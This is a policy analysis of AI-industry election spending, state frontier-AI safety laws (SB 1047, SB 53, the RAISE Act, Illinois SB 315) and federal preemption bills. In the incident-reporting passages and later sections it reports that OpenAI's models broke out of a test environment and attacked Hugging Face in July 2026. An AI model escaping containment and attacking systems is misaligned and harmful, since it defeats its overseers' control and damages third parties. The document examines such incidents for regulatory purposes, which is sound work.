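The two networks' totals add up to $117 million, which is $38 million more than the tracker found for every AI super PAC combined. Citation Needed, which publishes the tracker, counts only independent spending reported to the FEC, so its total leaves out state races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. The networks may also have included staff, polling and their nonprofits' advertisements, but that is a guess. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Stan puts its general-election spending at about $10 million. That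 leaves roughly $17 million of the $54 million to explain. (White's figure of $250 million is larger because it includes about $170 million from the crypto industry.)

### What the results can show

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time, and Public First's won 59%. The gap is weak evidence of which network was more effective, because a fund can raise its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. A fund that backed 90 certain winners and lost all ten of the close races it entered would have a 90% win rate.

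The crypto group Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent its general-election money mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

Primaries are a partial exception. A candidate who is certain to win in November may have faced a close primary, where money could have decided who took the seat. Leading the Future told reporters that it preferred primaries partly because it could make candidates better known and shape their views on AI early. Its spending may therefore have mattered in some of the safe seats its candidates won. The same may also be true of Public First's support for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who beat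 a primary challenger after one of its PACs spent more than $1.6 million to support her.

Losses are just as hard to interpret, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a wave that carried Democrats to victory in Texas as well as South Carolina. Florida's 25th District helps to separate the effect of party from that of AI policy, because the network that wanted lighter AI rules backed the Democrat and the network that wanted stricter ones backed the Republican. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 on Representative Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on his opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by five points. Across the closest races, most Republicans with AI money lost, whichever network had supported them. One district proves little, but party seems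 to explain these results better than AI policy does.

The timing of the spending also makes it look less effective. Building the Future entered the South Carolina race in the final weeks, once the seat appeared to be in danger. A fund that backs candidates who are already struggling will often lose, even if its money wins each of them a few extra votes.

Electing a candidate also doesn't guarantee that they will vote as the funders want. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI. Donalds supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. But Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received almost $600,000 of support, stresses innovation and competitiveness much as the network would like, though he might have done so without the money.

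Large funds are best suited to deterring legislators from pursuing safety bills, but this effect is the hardest to measure because a bill dropped to avoid a hostile campaign doesn't show up in election results. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that Leading the Future had set out to intimidate legislators in this way. Haworth opposes the network, and her view of its intentions isn't evidence that the threat worked. Better evidence would come from comparing how many legislators sponsored AI bills before and after the network launched, particularly among those who had reason to fear a primary challenge.

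White argues that much of the crypto PACs' leverage came from legislators' fear of their dominance, and that the November losses have reduced it. If Brown's return convinced each of the 50 legislators in the example that they would lose only 2 points to a hostile campaign instead of 10, each would support the rule even if no one else did. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, and plans to spend again in 2028.

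### Whether voters' attention weakens the industry

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has the most influence over issues with low "salience", meaning those that voters pay little attention to. Legislators gain few votes by learning about such issues or opposing the companies involved, so they tend to defer to the companies' lobbyists and experts. When salience is high, a politician can win votes by opposing the industry, and its technical knowledge matters less. Culpepper compared rules on hostile takeovers, which few voters follow, with rules on executive pay, which can make them furious.

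In the Grossman-Helpman model, more public attention would raise *a*, the weight legislators give to public welfare. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 would be enough to pass the rule in the earlier example. But attention helps only if voters want the rule. If they are angry about something else, legislators will respond to that instead.

Culpepper's argument also suggests why AI super PACs avoid mentioning AI in their advertisements. Donors can reward a friendly legislator with an advertisement about immigration without drawing attention to the issue they care about. By that standard, the attack on Bores was a mistake, because it turned a local primary into a national story about AI companies and elections.

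AI was certainly a more prominent issue by November. The 56% in NBC's exit poll combines the 23% of voters who called it crucial to their vote for Congress and the 33% who called it a major factor. Reports differ on what voters were asked about. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the question covered AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres.

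Yet in other polls, voters ranked the issue well below their main concerns. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the top concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin, which The Free Press Journal also cites, found strong opposition to data centres, but respondents ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. These findings are compatible, because a voter who rates issues one at a time can call half a dozen of them major but has to choose among them when asked for a ranking. The rankings are probably a better guide to whether a vote on AI could lose a legislator their seat, unless the race is close.

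The exit poll is even weaker evidence of support for frontier safety rules. In the same poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. People object to data centres because of electricity bills, the local environment and fear of losing their jobs. A legislator could answer most of these complaints by pausing construction or ending a tax break, but neither would make a developer test its models for dangerous capabilities. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, turned first to this kind of concession when he was worried about losing. After years of courting the industry, he promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, but he still lost.

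Voters' concerns go beyond data centres. Two-thirds told NBC that AI will do society more harm than good, and Nazzaro and Frazin suggest that data centres attract so much anger because they are among the few parts of AI development that people can see. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech. A legislator could use this wider distrust to build support for a frontier safety bill, but would have to explain how the bill related to voters' existing complaints.

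Even then, voters are more likely to notice whether a bill passes than what it contains. Few will follow an amendment that raises a computing threshold or lets a developer choose its own auditor, so if Culpepper's argument is right, the industry should have more influence over those details than over the final vote.

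## What US state legislatures enacted, and what was removed on the way

If the industry has more influence over a bill's details than over whether it passes, successive drafts should get weaker while the bill keeps passing by comfortable margins. This is roughly what happened in California and New York between 2024 and 2026. Illinois is a partial exception because its legislature enacted an audit requirement that the other two had dropped.

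### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version would have created a state body to oversee the development of frontier models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August Wiener dropped that body, leaving a smaller board, and narrowed the Attorney General's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for both changes in a letter, and Wiener credited the company when he accepted them.

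The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the form both houses passed, was still stricter than any of the state laws that followed. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to stop the training and shut down every copy under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and could not release it if the risk was "unreasonable".

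From 2026, the bill would have required an annual outside audit of compliance and a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction, damages, and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The penalties would have applied only to violations that harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

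The smaller board had nine seats, and its main job was to approve yearly updates to the computing thresholds. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so anyone working at one of those companies would have had to leave their job and sell any shares in it first.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. An override would have required two-thirds of each house, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. The Senate had passed the bill with more than enough votes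 for an override, but the Assembly had fallen six short, and the legislature did not attempt one.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). In its final report in June 2025, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party assessment.

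SB 53 began as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. The Assembly later added duties for large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. In July 2025 an Assembly committee also added third-party audits. It approved the bill 9 to 0 over the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

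The audits had been removed by the final votes in September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records those votes as 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Adding duties for developers had lost the bill eight senators' votes, but it still passed by a large majority.

The final law kept SB 1047's requirements for a published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections, along with its plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on dangerous releases, the audits and the damages. A developer only has to describe its approach to using third parties for testing, a much weaker requirement than the working group's emphasis on third-party assessment would suggest.

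SB 53's biggest weakness, that developers choose their own safeguards, was part of the bill's design, not a late concession. At the July hearing, the committee chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill was based on companies defining their own safety protocols, publishing them and then following them. The audits the committee wanted would have checked compliance with these company-written rules.

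### Three versions of New York's RAISE Act

The first version of the RAISE Act was close to SB 1047. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required yearly independent audits from the day it took effect, protected employees who reported dangers, and banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts could look past corporate structures set up to avoid liability. The maximum penalty was 5% of the developer's total spending on computing for its frontier models, and 15% for a repeat violation.

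Both houses passed the second version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in June, after the sponsors had removed the audits, the employee protections and the clause on corporate structures. The bill still banned dangerous releases and let the Attorney General seek an injunction. It replaced the percentage penalties with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which lowered the maximum for a developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing and raised it for one that had spent less.

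The June version also made it harder to hold a developer responsible when somebody else used its model to cause harm. The March version required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June version required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and that better design or security could have prevented it.

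Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, only after securing a promise of changes. New York governors can agree to sign a bill in return for a second one that amends it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with Bores. Her signing memorandum said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026.

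That bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), removed the ban on dangerous releases and the injunctions, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and moved the start date to January 2027. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing, the maximum first penalty fell from $50 million to $10 million to $1 million in a year. Some provisions remained stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a state office can write further rules.

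(The June version was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, which was 19 March. Going by these dates, the strict version seems to have been law in New York for about a week before the amendment postponed it.)

The second bill also changed which companies carry the heavier duties. The June version covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, while the amended version covers companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that had raised $3 billion and spent most of it on training, but sold almost nothing, would no longer be covered.

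### Illinois and the audit

Illinois legislators had California's and New York's laws as models. Representative Daniel Didech's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered both frontier models and chatbots used by children, and included third-party audits of large frontier developers. The law that passed, SB 315, includes audits but not the children's provisions.

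Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended SB 315 in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Secure AI is presumably the Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind SB 53, so a safety group and a developer may both have wanted the audit clause tightened. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the law. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

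The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors some independence. They must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor, may forbid note-taking and copying, and may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The developer publishes the report with redactions, and may also redact the version it must show the Attorney General on request. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the full report.

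Auditors check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. A developer whose framework promises little could pass every year with a dangerous model. An audit could still reveal that a developer had skipped tests it claimed to run, which outsiders currently have no reliable way to discover.

The Act delays the duty to have a framework, as well as the audits, until 2028, so during 2027 a developer will mainly have to file a disclosure statement, report incidents, publish basic information about new models and avoid misleading statements about risk.

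### The laws side by side

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Developers with a model over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million spent on training | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
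| **Testing** | Assess risk before release; keep records that let others repeat the tests | Follow own framework; publish summaries | Written test procedure; keep records that let others repeat the tests | As SB 53 | As SB 53, from 2028 |
| **Audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Power to stop a release** | Ban on unreasonable risk; injunctions | None | Ban on unreasonable risk; injunctions | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds |
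| **Incident reports** | 72 hours; no harm needed | 15 days; usually only after serious harm | 72 hours; no harm needed | 72 hours; incidents as SB 53 | 72 hours; incidents as SB 53 |
| **Liability** | Damages, including punitive damages, to the state | Penalties only | Penalties and injunctions | Penalties only | Penalties only |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
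| **Start** | 2025; audits and main penalties from 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. Neither act lets officials refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so filing is not the same as obtaining a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored the requirement for a year would pay $365,000, plus any fees it owed.

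All three enacted laws also require frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report critical incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. California's clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, begins "A large frontier developer that fails", and the other two use the same wording. A smaller developer's duty to report therefore has no penalty attached, so it fails one of the four tests of a binding rule.

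The row on incident reports may matter most, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The June version of the RAISE Act required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of technical controls, whenever this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 1047 had a similar definition, and the attack would probably have met both. Under the definition that California enacted and the other states copied, OpenAI has a good argument that it had nothing to report. Even under the June version, OpenAI might have argued that the models were not operating in New York. Hochul might also have vetoed that version if she couldn't amend it, leaving New York with no law.

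Although the amendment was weaker in some respects, it lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 or more deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

### Who asked for each cut

| What was lost | When | Who wanted it gone | Evidence that they caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body and wider penalties before harm, SB 1047 | August 2024 | Anthropic | Strong; the sponsor credited the company |
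| Everything else in SB 1047 | September 2024 | Newsom; OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill | Certain for Newsom; only sequence for the companies |
| Audits, SB 53 | July to September 2025 | The technology industry had objected to the bill | Sequence only |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million, SB 53 | 2025 | The technology industry had lobbied on the bill | Sequence only |
| Audits and employee protections, RAISE Act | March to June 2025 | Unknown | None |
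| Release ban, injunctions and higher penalties, RAISE Act | December 2025 to March 2026 | Hochul | Strong for Hochul; none for any company |
| Start in 2027 for audits, SB 315 | Spring 2026 | Unknown; Anthropic and others had raised concerns about the audits | Sequence only |

Most of these entries fall well short of the standard Carpenter and Moss set for capture. The best-documented company request is Anthropic's in 2024. Anthropic made it openly, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

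The largest cuts came from governors. California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bans on dangerous releases, which were much stricter than the rules either state now has. This suggests that the industry's influence may not be strongest among legislators. A governor is a single person to persuade and answers for the whole state's economy, while a legislator may have only a few technology workers in their district.

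But legislators risk less by voting for a strict bill if the governor is likely to veto it. Suppose a legislator expects to lose $10,000 in donations if a bill becomes law, and sees an 80% chance of a veto. The expected loss from supporting the bill is then only $2,000, and the legislator can still tell voters about the vote. Some of the 48 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 might have opposed it if their votes had been final. SB 53 is better evidence of what legislators will accept, because they had good reason to think that Newsom would sign it.

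### Why the bills passed at all

SB 53 passed over the technology industry's objections, and its duty to report critical incidents is binding. This refutes the strong claim that a legislature under industry influence cannot pass binding safety rules. It is harder to explain why the industry didn't stop the bill.

One reason is that the companies disagreed with each other. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes, which made it harder for other developers to argue that the bill was unworkable. In Illinois, the reported amendments addressing Anthropic's concerns changed how audits would work but kept the audit requirement. The public also had organised groups on its side, as Wilson's theory of entrepreneurial politics would predict. The groups behind SB 53 were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

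The duties were also close to what large developers already did, and New York's amended act contains a finding to that effect, much like California's. But this can't alone explain why they became law, because SB 1047 failed even though Wiener described it, too, as turning existing commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough and award damages if they weren't. Under SB 53, a company mainly has to do what it said it would do. Newsom could present that as helping the industry, as his office did in the title of its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

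High revenue thresholds kept the number of opponents small, because companies exempt from the heaviest duties had little reason to spend money fighting the bills.

Legislators' local interests may explain some of the difference between states. Illinois, where no leading frontier developer has its headquarters, passed the only audit requirement, and no House member voted against it. California has the most to lose if developers leave. But Illinois also acted last, when large developers already had to comply with California's law and prepare for New York's, so a third similar law added less compliance work than the first. Three states are too few to separate these explanations.

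At the signing in July, Governor JB Pritzker gave another motive, saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). States could act partly because federal attempts to displace their laws had not yet succeeded.

None of the three laws was a response to a disaster. Pritzker signed the last of them on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Legislatures can evidently pass modest safety rules without a crisis, although they may need one to restore the stricter provisions.

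### Capture or sound objections

The case for capture is strongest where the official reason for a change doesn't explain the change. Hochul objected that the RAISE Act was not specific enough. Legislators could have answered her by listing the tests a developer must run and the results that should delay a release. Instead, the amendment deleted the ban on dangerous releases. It also cut the penalties by 90%, although high penalties are easier to justify once the duties are clear.

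Matching California's law had a benefit, since a developer can comply more cheaply with two similar laws than with two different ones. But a lower maximum penalty helps only a company that expects to break the law or worries that a court might find it had.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 can't explain why he later signed SB 53. He criticised SB 1047 for targeting models by size and cost, but SB 53 uses the same threshold for computing power and adds one for company revenue. His objection may still have been sincere, and the working group may have changed his mind.

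Critics had the strongest grounds for objecting to the release ban. Suppose a developer's experts think there is a one in 10,000 chance that a model will help somebody kill 1,000 people, and rival experts think the chance is one in 100. The first estimate implies 0.1 expected deaths and the second implies 10. Neither group has a record of past releases to show that it is right, and the bill didn't say which of these risks would be unreasonable. Courts apply similar standards to cars and medicines, but they can draw on decades of accidents and established practice. A developer in 2025 could have tried hard to obey the ban and still not known whether it was breaking the law.

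The objection to audits was partly practical. Few organisations could competently audit a frontier developer in 2025, and a rushed requirement might have created a market for worthless certificates. Illinois's delay fits this explanation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay gives people about a year and a half to develop the expertise and infrastructure for audits.

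If practical problems were the main obstacle to audits, states should adopt them as auditors become available. If industry pressure was the main obstacle, audits should appear first where the industry is weakest. Illinois fits both predictions. A better test will be whether California and New York add a similar requirement to their own frontier laws once Illinois has shown that companies can meet it. (California has taken up outside verification separately, in SB 813 and AB 1405.)

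The penalty cuts look more like a response to developers' interests than to scientific uncertainty. But a governor might cut a penalty because she fears losing investment, even if no company asked her to, which would be industry influence but not capture.

### Enforcement so far

Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force by early December 2026, and nobody had publicly reported a penalty under it. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't rely on SB 53.

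A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex suggests why SB 53 is difficult to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework promised for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company can write its framework vaguely, and the Attorney General then has to prove what the company meant.

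The states will also be slow to publish information about incidents. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All three states will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers may be unable to tell which developer had an incident or whether the state responded.

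## Frontier AI safety bills in Congress and the bargain over state law

State safety laws give AI developers a reason to want a federal one. Because Congress can preempt state law, it can offer developers one set of rules for the whole country in return for accepting federal duties. This bargain avoids the determinacy paradox because it gives the industry a selfish reason to agree.

Suppose a developer expects to spend $60 million a year complying with state AI laws, and a proposed federal law would cost it $40 million a year. The developer would probably fight the federal law if it added to the state laws, bringing the total to $100 million, but might lobby for it if it replaced them and saved the developer $20 million. The public gains from replacing state laws only if the federal duties protect people better than the state laws would have, including laws that states haven't passed yet.

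A federal floor saves the developer less because it leaves stricter state laws in place. If those laws added $15 million to the $40 million federal cost, the saving would fall from $20 million to $5 million.

### Preemption with nothing in return

The first attempt to block state AI laws required nothing of developers in return. It was a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill that the House passed by a single vote in May 2025. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* names Andreessen Horowitz and Meta as the moratorium's most aggressive industry backers. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

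That procedure is for taxes and spending, which is probably why the Senate's version set conditions on federal funding. States that kept regulating AI would have lost access to $500 million in new broadband grants, and a state that took any of the new money risked its share of the full $42.5 billion programme. The Senate's rules might still have forced the provision out, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*.

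Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did the House Freedom Caucus and more than 140 civil society groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked her party's leader to remove it. The moratorium's supporters cut it to five years and tried to exempt laws on subjects such as child abuse material, but only if those laws imposed no "undue or disproportionate burden". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

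That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so nearly all of its supporters must have abandoned it once they expected to lose. By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order couldn't repeal state laws, but it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money.

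Two states backed away from AI laws in the following months. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought against the original. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's transparency bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing suggests federal pressure mattered, though legislators in either state may have had other reasons.

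In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". It opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, now led a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and artists. Her change of position suggests that some opponents of the moratorium objected mainly to getting nothing in return for preemption.

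### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would impose safety duties on AI developers in exchange for preempting state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

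In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The freeze covered much more than frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named a California law it would block, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A company too small for the federal duties would therefore have escaped that law without taking on any duties in exchange.

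The draft also had a sunset clause that would end the audits, the transparency duties and the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them. A sunset usually helps a rule's opponents, but this one would also end developers' protection from state law, giving them a reason to seek renewal too.

States would still have lost three years to the freeze. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the freeze would have covered the first two years of Illinois's audits. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said on the panel Keith reported on. In June, he and 202 other state legislators, from 42 states, had signed a letter opposing the freeze.

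Reactions only partly followed the line between industry and everyone else. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups as supporters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the critics. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson, who also co-leads the election network Public First, wanted stricter safeguards but called restricting states' power to act "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

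### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft and introduced its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

- **Frontier developers**, which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a report on each new model they release and report critical safety incidents.
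- **Large frontier developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
- **Very large frontier developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, must also hire a licensed independent verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

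The bill is stricter than the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers could no longer choose their safeguards freely. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Losing control of a frontier model counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires death or injury. Under the bill's definition, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, though it could still have disputed whether it had "lost control" of its models.

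#### The power to halt a model

Through a two-stage process, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can then ask for a hearing, but it generally can't go to court yet, except to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional.
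2. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written reasons. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

How much power this gives the Secretary depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" has to mean more than that, and a court might agree.

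#### Which state laws would fall

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. This ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at state laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, but a state could argue that an obligation already in force isn't "new."

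The preemption doesn't match the federal duties exactly. The part on incident reports covers incidents involving any AI model, so it could stop a state from requiring reports about smaller models that the federal Act leaves alone. (Its heading mentions only "frontier AI", which might persuade a court to read it more narrowly.)

However, the clause doesn't clearly preempt a state ban on releasing dangerous models, of the kind that Newsom vetoed and Hochul removed, because such a ban isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. Developers would probably still argue that the ban conflicts with the Secretary's powers.

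States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and could sue developers for the federal penalties.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The draft's details come from press reports, and its coverage thresholds come from a policy framework Anthropic published in June, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

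| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Anyone training a model over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for those above both a revenue and a spending threshold | Developers of very large models that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| **Who may halt a model** | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
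| **Size of harm** | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| **Source of harm** | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; loss of control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
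| **Outside assessment** | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| **State laws that fall** | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Anthropic's coverage is wider in one respect. A company that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would meet Anthropic's threshold but stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier.

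The main difference is that, when a model's danger is in dispute, the model stops under the FRONTIER Act while the developer challenges the order, but keeps running under Anthropic's draft until a judge agrees to stop it.

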